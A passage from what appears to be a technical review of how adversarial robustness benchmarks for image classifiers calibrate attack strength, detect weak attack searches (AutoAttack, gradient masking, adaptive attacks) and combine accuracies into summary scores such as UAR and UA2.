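| Second | 82.1 (ε = 2) | 79.8 (ε = 12.5) | 83.2 (ε = 0.5) | 83.8 (ε = 256) |
| Third | 76.2 (ε = 4) | 79.8 (ε = 25) | 78.1 (ε = 2) | 79.0 (ε = 512) |
| Fourth | 66.9 (ε = 8) | 66.2 (ε = 400) | 75.6 (ε = 4) | 68.4 (ε = 2,048) |
| Fifth | 40.1 (ε = 16) | 44.7 (ε = 800) | 57.0 (ε = 8) | 67.9 (ε = 4,096) |
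| Largest | 12.9 (ε = 32) | 14.6 (ε = 1,600) | 22.5 (ε = 16) | 64.7 (ε = 8,192) |
| Sum of ATA values | 362.8 | 369.1 | 402.3 | 449.6 |

The score for a model $M$ under one attack is its Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), which divides the model's total accuracy over the six sizes by the total ATA:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A, M) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

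Suppose a model has accuracies of 84, 78, 60, 35, 10 and 2% under the six Elastic attacks. These add up to 269, which is 66.9% of the ATA total of 402.3, so the UAR is 66.9. Using only the two smallest distortion sizes would give a UAR of 95.8, and using only the two largest would give 15.1.

The formula can also convert a score back into an average accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50's score of 24.9 against Elastic corresponds to an average accuracy of 16.7% over the six sizes, and its score of 2.7 against L∞ corresponds to 1.6%.

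A UAR of 100 is hard to reach because ATA takes the best network separately at each size, so its six values can come from different networks. Even networks trained against Elastic, with ε = 2, 4 and 8, had UARs of 68, 81 and 91 against Elastic itself. The best network for a given size had usually been trained with a larger maximum size. Training draws a random size between zero and the maximum for each batch of images, so a network trained with a maximum of 8 mostly sees weaker attacks.

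### What equal difficulty leaves unequal

The matching works well for Gabor, whose six ATA values differ from those of L∞ by 2.3 points on average, but fails for Fog, where the average difference is 14.5 points. Raising the size of the Fog attack from 2,048 to 8,192 lowered the ATA by only 3.7 points, so there was no hard version to choose. The accuracy never came near 25%, so Kang and colleagues presumably stopped at 8,192 because the images were becoming unrecognisable.

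Dividing by the ATA total corrects for Fog being easier on average. A model with an average accuracy of 50% has a UAR of 82.7 against L∞ and 66.7 against Fog. But the hard distortion sizes are still missing for Fog, so a Fog score contains little information about how a model behaves when even a specialised network struggles.

ATA also depends on how the evaluator runs the attack, so a published value is valid only for the attack settings that produced it. At an L2 size of 1,200, Kang and colleagues report an ATA of 72.6%. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the same type of network against L2 noise, on the same 100 classes, and measured 41.0% at the same size. Kang and colleagues aimed each attack at one random wrong class and picked the best of several networks, while Laidlaw and colleagues used AutoAttack, which counts any wrong class as a success. Dividing the second network's 41.0% by the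 published ATA gives a score of about 56, even though that network was trained on exactly this distortion.

Reusing the published ATA values is still practical, because a developer then needs only six evaluations per attack and no extra training. Kang and colleagues estimate that one evaluation on the ImageNet subset takes one hour on a graphics processor, while one adversarial training run takes more than 192 hours. They recommend keeping the same values even for models with other architectures, so that all scores have the same denominator.

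A ratio measures how much of the achievable robustness a defence has reached, which is more useful to researchers than to people deploying a model. Deployers also need the plain accuracy, because if a classifier gets 80% of attacked pictures wrong, users suffer those errors whether or not a specially trained network would have done better.

### Reference accuracy in MultiRobustBench

Dai and colleagues use the same idea with different reference models. For each attack in MultiRobustBench, they trained three ResNet-18 networks, a smaller version of the ResNet-50, for 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data. The reference accuracy is the average robust accuracy of these three networks. The benchmark computes its competitiveness ratio from a model's accuracy divided by this reference accuracy, times 100.

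In the formal definition, the denominator is the highest accuracy that any model of the same class could reach, so no model in the class could score above 100. That accuracy is unknown, and the three trained networks only approximate it. If they reached 50, 52 and 54%, the reference would be 52%, and the third network would score 104.

Larger architectures can also push scores above 100. Several models on the leaderboard are much larger than a ResNet-18, and some were trained on additional data. Dai and colleagues say the small reference model not only takes little compute to train but also lets the score reflect improvements from architecture. The drawback is that readers cannot tell from a high score alone whether it comes from the defence method or the larger network.

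How well the researchers trained the reference matters most. In Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with ResNet-50, a network trained against the warping attack StAdv at its usual size was 53.9% accurate under that attack. Another network, trained only on LPIPS-bounded images, reached 64.5%, so it would score 120 with the first network as the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a new StAdv network with twice the usual distortion size, and it was 76.1% accurate under the ordinary StAdv attack. With this network as the reference, the LPIPS-trained network would score 85.

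ReColorAdv gave a similar result. Doubling the distortion size in training raised the specialist network's accuracy from 65.0 to 81.2%, which would lower the score of one LPIPS-trained network from 109 to 87. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that training on a wider range of distortions helps a network withstand the attack on new pictures. ATA partly guards against this problem because it takes the best result over networks trained at several sizes. A score above 100 may therefore mean that the defence is excellent or that the reference network is mediocre, and only comparison with a better-trained reference can show which.

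MultiRobustBench instead uses 20 evenly spaced sizes for each attack, for example L∞ bounds from 0.005 to 0.1 and L2 bounds from 0.125 to 2.5. It divides accuracy by a separate reference at every size rather than choosing sizes that match in difficulty across attacks. UAR adds up the accuracies before dividing.

Dividing a model's accuracy by the reference accuracy at each attack size, then averaging, gives more weight to the hardest attacks, where the reference is low. This can inflate the score of a useless model. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a program that answers "cat" for every picture is right 10% of the time under any attack. If the reference accuracy is 80% at one size and 20% at another, the program scores 12.5 and 50, an average of about 31. Adding the accuracies across sizes before dividing would give 20. The effect is small with 100 classes and negligible with 1,000.

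### Visibility to people

An evaluator can also measure how easily people notice each attack, without using a model. Laidlaw and colleagues did this with a test of just-noticeable differences, which psychologists use to find the smallest change that people can detect. Participants saw an original picture and an attacked copy in random order, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and judged whether the two were the same.

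The study tested each of its seven attacks at a small, a medium and a large bound, and collected about five answers for each of 2,800 pairs of pictures. An attack's perceptibility is the share of pairs that people called different. Some control pairs contained the same picture twice, and people called 4.1% of those different, so a perceptibility of 6 or 7% is barely above the false-alarm rate.

The researchers made the attacked pictures against networks trained to resist the attack being used. An attack often has to distort a picture more to fool a robust network. Kang and colleagues found that L∞ noise with the same bound, 32, looked much stronger in pictures made against networks trained on larger distortions. How visible an attack is therefore depends on the target model as well as on ε, and a distortion with the same ε may be less visible when the target is an ordinary network.

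Laidlaw and colleagues also published how often each attack fooled the network trained against it. Subtracting that rate from 100 gives a reference accuracy, so the two ways of measuring strength can be compared on the same attacks. Each cell below gives the values for the small, medium and large bounds.

| Attack | Pairs that people called different, % | Accuracy of a network trained against the attack, % |
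|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 7, 11, 39 | 69.6, 55.7, 44.3 |
| L2 | 8, 12, 51 | 59.4, 41.0, 11.5 |
| JPEG | 6, 16, 51 | 80.5, 74.8, 56.0 |
| StAdv | 8, 17, 37 | 71.9, 65.3, 44.6 |
| ReColorAdv | 14, 42, 75 | 85.2, 69.2, 28.9 |
| Perceptual PGD | 7, 9, 25 | 52.1, 31.4, 8.2 |
| Lagrangian attack | 14, 27, 45 | 23.5, 1.6, 0.0 |

An evaluator can match these attacks on difficulty for a trained network or on visibility to people, but not on both. Trained networks kept almost the same accuracy under the large JPEG attack (56.0%) and the medium L∞ attack (55.7%), but people noticed JPEG in 51% of pairs and L∞ in 11%. The large L2 attack is exactly as visible as the large JPEG attack, yet it cut the networks' accuracy to 11.5%. Part of that 44-point gap may come from the search, since Laidlaw and colleagues ran AutoAttack only for L2 and L∞, but probably not all of it.

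Laidlaw and colleagues describe bounds with the same label (small, medium or large) as similarly perceptible. At the medium bound, this is roughly true for L∞, L2, JPEG and StAdv, whose changes people noticed in 11 to 17% of pairs, but not for ReColorAdv, whose changes they noticed in 42%, slightly more often than those of the large L∞ attack. The study tried only three sizes per attack, each double the last, so it could not match visibility closely. The small ReColorAdv bound, at 14%, would have matched the other medium attacks better. The paper's ImageNet results use the medium bounds, so they allow ReColorAdv a more visible distortion than the other attacks.

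Evaluators can't run a human study for every new attack, so they need a model of perception to estimate how perceptible its distortions are to people. LPIPS distance calculated with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with perceptibility, which supports using LPIPS for this. The correlation was almost as high with a ResNet-50 given standard training. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS matched people's judgements better than the L2 distance between the images did.

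The correlation compares averages over many pictures for each attack, so it doesn't show that LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a change in a particular picture. Attacks with the same LPIPS bound can also differ in visibility. With a bound of 0.5, people noticed Perceptual PGD in 9% of pairs and the Lagrangian attack in 27%. The Lagrangian attack may produce pictures closer to the bound, in which case evaluators should compare the distances the pictures actually reach instead of the bounds.

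Matching visibility makes most sense when the attacker has to stay unnoticed, as when a human moderator will also check an uploaded picture. It makes less sense for an advertiser trying to get past an ad blocker, who does not mind if people see that the ad has changed. The test also works poorly for snow, polygons and other overlays. People would probably notice any overlay large enough to fool a model in nearly every pair, so small and large versions would get almost the same score.

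### Levels chosen by hand

For ImageNet-UA (2023), Kaufmann and colleagues chose a low, a medium and a high distortion size for each attack. They searched extensively for the most effective PGD step size, but they give no formula relating the distortion sizes of different attacks. The main score, UA2, uses the medium size. The last column below gives the average accuracy at that size over the ten models in the paper's main comparison.

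| Attack | Low, medium and high ε | High divided by low | Average model accuracy at medium ε, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 | 3.3 | 28.0 |
| Elastic | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 | 5.0 | 25.2 |
| JPEG | 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 | 6.0 | 15.3 |
| Gabor | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 3.0 | 14.7 |
| Glitch | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 2.3 | 13.5 |
| Snow | 10, 15, 25 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 | 3.0 | 10.4 |
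| Pixel | 3, 5, 10 | 3.3 | 9.0 |

Attacks labeled "medium" therefore differ considerably in difficulty. At that level, the ten models were about three times as accurate under Wood as under Pixel. The increases between levels also differ, with the JPEG size growing sixfold from low to high while the Glitch size little more than doubles. If a model's accuracy falls faster under JPEG than under Glitch, the larger increase in size may be the only reason.

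Dai and colleagues object to plain accuracies because the inherent difficulty of the attacks can bias an average over them. Dividing by a reference would remove some of this bias, but it would not make the attacks equally hard for every model, because any single figure for an attack's difficulty depends on the model used to measure it. JPEG was the easiest of the eight attacks for the ResNet-50 trained on L2 noise. For ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network without adversarial training, JPEG was the hardest, with 0.0% accuracy. Under Kaleidoscope, the ResNet-50 had 0.3% accuracy and ConvNeXt-V2-large had 16.1%.

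The human labelling study is a partial check on the chosen levels. People recognised objects about equally well under every medium-level attack except Glitch, so the levels come fairly close to keeping objects equally recognisable across attacks. For attacks that anyone can see, this matters more than visibility. An evaluator could also use such a study to tune the attack sizes, for instance by weakening Glitch until people recognise nine pictures in ten.

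Choosing levels by hand takes little compute. Calibrating eight attacks at six sizes by adversarial training would take at least 48 training runs. Kang and colleagues give 192 processor hours for one run on the 100-class subset, so the total would be more than 9,000 hours, and the full ImageNet is about ten times as large. Hand-chosen levels also keep the accuracies easy to interpret, because no score depends on the quality of a reference model. But another team could reasonably have chosen different levels, which would change how much each attack influences the average.

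Each set of levels also applies to only one implementation. Elastic sizes run from 0.25 to 16 in the first ImageNet-UA, where they limit the components of each displacement vector, and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the 2023 version, which uses an L2 norm. Even within the 2023 version, the medium Snow size is 15 for ImageNet and 4 for CIFAR-10. A paper that reports "Elastic, ε = 0.5" therefore needs to name the version and dataset to identify the attack.

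### Reporting accuracy at every size

Evaluators can reduce their dependence on any one choice of size by publishing the whole curve of accuracy against ε. Dai and colleagues compute this curve with at most five attacks per picture, instead of one at each of 20 sizes. They start in the middle of the range and move to smaller sizes if the attack succeeds or larger ones if it fails, until they find the smallest size that makes the model err. The curve then shows the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly at each size.

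The shortcut assumes that an attack that succeeds at one size also succeeds at every larger size. This holds for a perfect attacker if each larger permitted set contains the smaller ones, but a real search can fail at a larger size even if it succeeded at a smaller one.

Curves for warping and noise still have different units on the horizontal axis, so the MultiRobustBench website also has a plot with the reference accuracy on that axis instead of ε. Two attacks that are equally hard for the reference network then appear at the same horizontal position, and any vertical gap between them shows how differently the tested model performs on the two.

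## How weak attack optimization inflates scores

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure, and the size of the excess depends on how well the evaluator's attack searched. The excess would matter less if it were the same for every model. Let $R$ be a model's true robust accuracy, $\hat R$ the measured figure and $s \ge 0$ the excess. For two models A and B,

$$\hat R_A - \hat R_B = (R_A - R_B) + (s_A - s_B)$$

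Model A can therefore lead because it is more robust or because the attack works less well on it.

Evaluators rarely know how far a measured score exceeds a model's true robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes an exception, an MNIST network trained in a way that makes robustness proofs possible. At an L∞ bound of 0.3, a proof guarantees that the network classifies at least 93.32% of the test images correctly under any attack. The strongest attacks left 93.96% correctly classified, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 points. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that such proofs often need a network designed for them. For most models, evaluators have only the upper bound that attacks provide.

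### Steps, losses and targets

PGD can fail because its steps are too small or too few. With a bound of 8 and steps of 0.1, twenty steps change a pixel value by at most 2, so the attack leaves most of the permitted range unused. Very large steps are also a problem, because steps of 16 move every value to one end of its permitted range and the attack can't settle on a value in between.

Running PGD for more steps does not reliably strengthen the attack. Croce and Hein ran it for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes, and the loss tended to level off below what a better search reached. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the perturbation bound and checks progress at set points, including after steps 22 and 41 of a 100-step run. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then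 continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

The attack's loss function can also inflate measured robustness. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. If the true class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 4, the true class has a probability of about 0.88, and the gradient is useful. If the developer multiplies all logits by 100, the classifier makes the same decisions, but the probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

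Croce and Hein proposed a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. With $t$ as the true class's logit, $w$ as the highest logit of any wrong class, and $m_1$ and $m_3$ as the largest and third-largest logits overall, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w - t}{m_1 - m_3}$$

In the example, this is (8 − 10)/(10 − 4), or about −0.33, before and after the multiplication. One CIFAR-10 defence classified 81.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 79.7% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 41.2% under Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the new loss.

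Across 43 L∞-trained models, the choice of loss affected measured accuracy more than the step size did. Under the PGD setting that most often worked best, average accuracy was 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with the new loss. Switching to Auto-PGD while keeping cross-entropy lowered average accuracy only from 54.8% to 54.0%.

An attacker can also aim for one particular wrong class, but this helps only if the class is well chosen. For the first ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues picked the target class at random. With 100 classes, a random wrong class has a 1 in 11 chance of being one of the nine wrong classes the model scores highest. Croce and Hein target each of those nine in turn. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this found more adversarial examples than the untargeted attack for 35 of 36 models, and it lowered one model's accuracy from 48.4% to 35.9%.

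### Masked gradients

Researchers call it gradient masking when a model has no useful gradients for an attack to follow. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the researchers examine defences whose design causes this, and distinguish three mechanisms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence includes a non-differentiable operation.
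- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly change the input or the network, so a single gradient describes only one random draw.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients often come from defences that run a network repeatedly on its own output, such as an optimization loop that cleans up the picture first.

Non-differentiable operations, randomness and optimization loops can obfuscate the gradients an attack uses, but they don't remove adversarial examples. An evaluator can replace the non-differentiable operation with a smooth approximation, average the gradient over many random draws, or reformulate the search to avoid the loop. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, all from a 2018 machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers circumvented six of these completely and one partially.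 The other two used forms of adversarial training.

Another defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change in the picture changes which outputs are kept, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In Croce and Hein's tests, the better of two gradient-based Auto-PGD attacks reduced accuracy to 32.3%, but a random search that used no gradients reduced it to 20.4%. All the attacks together reduced it to 18.5%.

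Dai and colleagues avoid some of these problems in MultiRobustBench by accepting only models with a deterministic forward pass, nonzero gradients and no optimization loop. This rule excludes models whose robustness their attacks would probably measure inaccurately. The attacks can still miss adversarial examples for the remaining models, because a nonzero gradient can point in an unhelpful direction.

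### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, whose fixed settings need no tuning for each model. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy loss and one with the targeted DLR loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the model's output scores. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks makes the model misclassify it.

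Using a variety of attacks matters because each attack is weaker than the best one on some models, sometimes by a wide margin. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left one model's accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and under 12 for Auto-PGD with the targeted loss.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the developers' own, which came from a version of PGD that used far more computation. AutoAttack also lowered the figures for all nine evaluations of randomized defences, seven by more than 10 points.

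These corrections changed the models' ranking. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 47.0% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, the defence's accuracy fell to 26.9% and their network's fell to 44.0%.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Researchers still use it widely to test robustness to pixel noise, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark.

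### DINOv2 under a stronger search

DINOv2 ViT-large has the highest average score in the main results of the 2023 ImageNet-UA paper. It is a vision transformer pretrained on a very large image set and not adversarially trained. It also kept 15.3% accuracy under L∞ noise with a bound of 4/255, while no other model without adversarial training kept more than 0.5%. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore ran AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks on it and, for comparison, on a ResNet-50 trained against L∞ noise. The table gives both models' ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

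| Search | ResNet-50 at 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | DINOv2 ViT-large at 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.8, 38.9, 23.9 | 16.7, 15.3, 14.4 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 46.2, 37.9, 22.6 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 |
| Both Auto-PGD attacks | 43.6, 33.8, 18.4 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |

At 4/255, the stronger search lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 5.1 points and removed all of DINOv2's apparent robustness. (One table in the paper gives DINOv2's L∞ accuracy as 27.7%, but this seems to be its average over the eight core attacks, copied into the wrong column.)

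The PGD results already suggested that the attack on DINOv2 wasn't using the many extra images that a larger bound allows. Quadrupling the bound from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 22.9 points but DINOv2's by only 2.3.

PGD's 50 steps of 0.004 could cover more than twelve times the bound of 4/255, so distance did not limit the attack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy removed 14.5 of the 15.3 points, probably mostly because it adapts the step size and adds momentum, although AutoAttack's default of 100 steps may also have helped. On the 100-class subset, accuracy at 4/255 fell from 39.7% under PGD to 17.3% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and to 0.0% when the attack with the targeted loss was added, so the targeted loss mattered much more there.

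Image classifiers trained without adversarial training normally have near-zero accuracy under a strong attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared many classifiers and found that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all such models to below 10%. The paper used a milder attack for its main results because AutoAttack left too little difference between these models. A weak attack can be useful for comparing them, but the resulting accuracies are weak evidence of how the models would fare against a determined attacker.

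### What this implies for the other attacks

DINOv2's scores on the eight core attacks also come from PGD, applied to hidden variables instead of pixels. If DINOv2's gradients are a poor guide for PGD on pixels, they may also be a poor guide when PGD adjusts snowflakes or polygons. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest AutoAttack as a comparison for future work, but they report no stronger search for the core attacks.

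In the main results, PGD reduced the scores of all five other models without adversarial training to nearly zero under L∞ noise. This allows a rough check on DINOv2's scores. If DINOv2 does much better than these five on a core attack, one possible reason is that the attack's search failed.

| Attack | DINOv2 ViT-large, % | Best of the five other models, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
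| Kaleidoscope | 46.2 | 24.3 | +21.9 |
| L∞ noise (PGD) | 15.3 | 0.5 | +14.8 |
| JPEG | 14.3 | 0.2 | +14.1 |
| Snow | 14.2 | 4.3 | +9.9 |
| Wood | 39.7 | 34.4 | +5.3 |
| Pixel | 17.2 | 15.5 | +1.7 |
| Elastic | 42.6 | 42.5 | +0.1 |
| Gabor | 29.9 | 32.0 | −2.1 |
| Glitch | 17.7 | 23.8 | −6.1 |

DINOv2's JPEG score is the most doubtful. The JPEG attack is close to ordinary pixel noise, and DINOv2's lead under it is almost the same as the L∞ lead that disappeared. If its true JPEG accuracy were zero, its average would fall from 27.7% to 25.9%, barely above the next model's 25.8%.

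Snow and Kaleidoscope are harder to judge. DINOv2 may really be better at recognising partly covered objects, and much of Kaleidoscope's damage to some models comes from random polygons, before any search. Under Elastic, Pixel, Gabor and Glitch, DINOv2 is at most 1.7 points ahead of models on which PGD demonstrably works for pixel noise, so a failed search isn't needed to explain these scores.

The core scores may still be right. The hidden variables define a different search problem from pixels, Kaufmann and colleagues tuned the step size for each attack, and the core attacks run for 80 to 100 steps instead of 50. A model can also be fully vulnerable to pixel noise and still partly resist warping. But the L∞ result removes one reason to trust the scores, because PGD failed on this model in the one case where someone checked it against a stronger search.

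### How hard the suites search

The number of steps varies widely between suites:

| Suite | Attacks | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-UA, first version | all | 200, towards one random wrong class |
| ImageNet-UA, 2023 | eight core attacks | 80 to 100 |
| ImageNet-UA, 2023 | eleven extra attacks | 30 to 80 |
| CIFAR-10 version of the 2023 suite | eight core attacks | 20 to 80 |
| MultiRobustBench | StAdv and ReColorAdv | 20 |
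| MultiRobustBench | LPIPS attacks | 40 |
| MultiRobustBench | Elastic and two JPEG attacks | default settings of the first ImageNet-UA |

The same attack can have very different budgets on different datasets. Snow, for instance, gets 100 steps on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10.

The first version uses 200 steps, but it may not be the strictest test because its targets are random. Kang and colleagues repeated their ImageNet evaluation with 50 steps and found only minor differences. This suggests that their search had stopped improving by then, but it could have been stuck rather than have found the strongest attack. They also used adversarially trained networks, on which PGD usually works well, so their check is weak evidence about a model like DINOv2.

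For Lp noise, Dai and colleagues use two of AutoAttack's four components, targeted Auto-PGD and FAB. To save time, they leave out the other two, including Square Attack, the only component that needs no gradients. Weak searches also affect the reference accuracies in MultiRobustBench, which come from similar attacks. If a model's true accuracy is 30% and its reference accuracy is 60%, the model should score 50 (30/60). If weak searches overstate both accuracies by 10 points, it scores about 57 (40/70).

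Using gradients at all makes a much larger difference than any of these settings. Kaufmann and colleagues compared their gradient search with a randomized grid search that tried 1,000 settings of the hidden variables per picture. Average accuracy on the core attacks was 74.1% with the grid search and 7.2% with the gradient search. They don't name the model they tested, but a gap this large shows that random trials are a poor substitute when gradients work. The comparison doesn't show whether the gradient search comes close to the worst case.

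Scores can differ even within one paper. A standard ResNet-50 averages 1.6% accuracy on the core attacks in the main results, but 13.2% in a 1,000-image experiment on whether attacks made against one model also fool others. Under the Gabor attack, its accuracy is 0.9% in the main results and 30.4% in the experiment. Chance differences between samples cannot explain such a gap, so the distortion sizes or search settings probably differed, though the paper doesn't specify which.

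### Why AutoAttack doesn't carry over directly

Parts of AutoAttack would be easy to reuse in the ImageNet-UA attacks. The DLR loss depends only on the classifier's logits, so any gradient attack can use it. Auto-PGD needs a bounded set and a way to return to it, and the ImageNet-UA attacks have both, because they limit the L2 or L∞ norm of their hidden variables. An evaluator could therefore replace PGD with Auto-PGD in these attacks without redesigning them.

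FAB and Square Attack are harder to transfer. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, which assumes that a change of size zero leaves the image unchanged. Kaleidoscope breaks this assumption because it lays polygons over the image before the search begins. Square Attack's random changes are suited to norm-bounded pixel noise, and a good random search over snowflake brightness would need different ones.

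Attacks outside ImageNet-UA differ even more. *TaFD* (2026) describes them as optimizing rotations, fields of pixel displacements, latent variables or colour mappings, often without a tight norm limit. StAdv penalises uneven warping, and no simple formula returns a picture to the set that an LPIPS limit permits. Someone would have to design several different searches for each family and test them on many models, as Croce and Hein did for pixel noise.

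Newer work on attack ensembles has improved the search for pixel noise. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that AutoAttack gives an evaluator no way to tell a strong defence from a weak attack. They run a large pool of attacks, each looking for the smallest change that fools the model, and keep the smallest one found for each picture. The resulting curve of accuracy against ε is their "attack frontier". They then rate a single attack $a$ by how close its own curve comes to the frontier:

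$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \mathrm{Area}_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \mathrm{Area}_{\text{frontier}}}$$

Here $\rho(0)$ is the accuracy on unaltered pictures, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the perturbation size at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. The areas are those under the two curves up to that size. Suppose $\rho(0)$ is 0.9, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 1, the area under the attack's curve is 0.4 and the area under the frontier is 0.3. The attack scores 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

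Scionis and colleagues use these ratings to choose small attack ensembles limited to a fixed number of queries, which are forward and backward passes through the model. They tested the ensembles on 13 defences not used to choose them. With 4,000 queries per picture, the ensemble for L2 noise matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13. The ensemble for L1 noise did so on eight with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000.

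These ensembles cover L1, L2 and L∞ noise and L0, which counts changed pixel values, but not warping, weather or recolouring. The frontier idea would also apply to those families, though it requires a varied pool of attacks. If PGD were the only search used for simulated snow, it would set the frontier itself and score a perfect 1 even if it performed badly.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

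A fixed package of attacks can miss weaknesses that an attacker who studies the model would find. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to consider what could defeat a particular defence and try it. They consider the default settings of even the best attacks insufficient, because researchers tuned those settings on earlier defences.

According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from near zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had undergone an adaptive evaluation, and circumvented every one. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field.

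The original evaluations often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence and didn't adjust it to the new one. Others used a loss that didn't track whether the attack succeeded, so even the picture with the highest loss could have been one the model classified correctly. Some developers combined their defence with adversarial training but used a weak attack in training, and the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers.

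*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) covers nine defences that adjust the picture or the model during classification. None was significantly more robust than ordinary fixed models, and some weakened the model they were meant to protect.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, which is a problem for a benchmark that has to run the same test on every model. Such a benchmark can still fix the set of permitted perturbations and let the method of searching it vary. *RobustBench* (2020), a leaderboard for Lp robustness, does this by inviting outside researchers to submit evaluations with adaptive attacks.

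### Checks for a failed search

Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues list signs that an attack has searched badly. Several of their checks need no pixel norm, so they would also work for warping or simulated snow:

- **Larger distortions:** accuracy should fall steadily as ε grows, and eventually reach the level of guessing. DINOv2's nearly flat PGD curve fails this check.
- **More steps:** doubling the number of steps should not find many more adversarial examples. If it does, the search ended too early.
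- **Weaker attacks:** a search with many small steps should beat a single large step, and an attack with gradients should beat random noise, gradient-free searches and examples made against other models. The defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer fails this check.
- **Known weak models:** a new attack should succeed on defences that other researchers have already broken.

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, not just by average accuracy. If two attacks each leave 40% accuracy but succeed on different images, the model's robust accuracy is below 40%. Carlini and colleagues also warn that passing every check is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation.

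Kaufmann and colleagues ran some checks of this kind on their core attacks. Accuracy fell with more optimization and with larger distortions, but they plotted averages over all the models they tested, and a failed search on one model would hardly change such an average. They also found that direct attacks were stronger than attacks transferred from other models, but they compared the two on four models, which did not include DINOv2.

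## Averages, worst cases and unions as summary scores

A test with eight attacks gives each model eight accuracies, but a leaderboard needs one number. Evaluators can average the accuracies, take the lowest, or count the pictures that a model classifies correctly under every attack. These scores can rank the same models differently because each corresponds to a different kind of attacker.

### The basic scores

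The main score of the 2023 ImageNet-UA is a plain average. Kaufmann and colleagues call it Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy, or UA2. For a model $f$ and the set $\mathbf{A}$ of eight core attacks, it is

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A \in \mathbf{A}} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_A, f)$$

where Acc is the robust accuracy under attack $A$ at its medium size $\varepsilon_A$.

The first version of the benchmark averages relative scores instead. Its mean Unforeseen Attack Robustness (mUAR) is the average UAR over the six scored attacks:

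$$\mathrm{mUAR}(f) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{A} \mathrm{UAR}(A, f)$$

Each UAR compares the model with networks trained against the attack, so an mUAR of 50 does not mean the model gets half of the attacked pictures right. Neither UA2 nor mUAR includes accuracy on unaltered pictures, which can change a lot even when the score stays nearly the same. When Kang and colleagues doubled the L2 size used in training from 2,400 to 4,800, mUAR fell only from 50.7 to 50.5, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 76.8% to 68.3%.

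Accuracy under the worst single attack is the lowest of the accuracies, $\min_A \mathrm{Acc}(A, f)$. Union accuracy is the share of pictures that survive every attack. Let $c_A(j)$ be 1 if the model classifies picture $j$ correctly under attack $A$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ pictures,

$$\mathrm{Union}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \min_{A} c_A(j)$$

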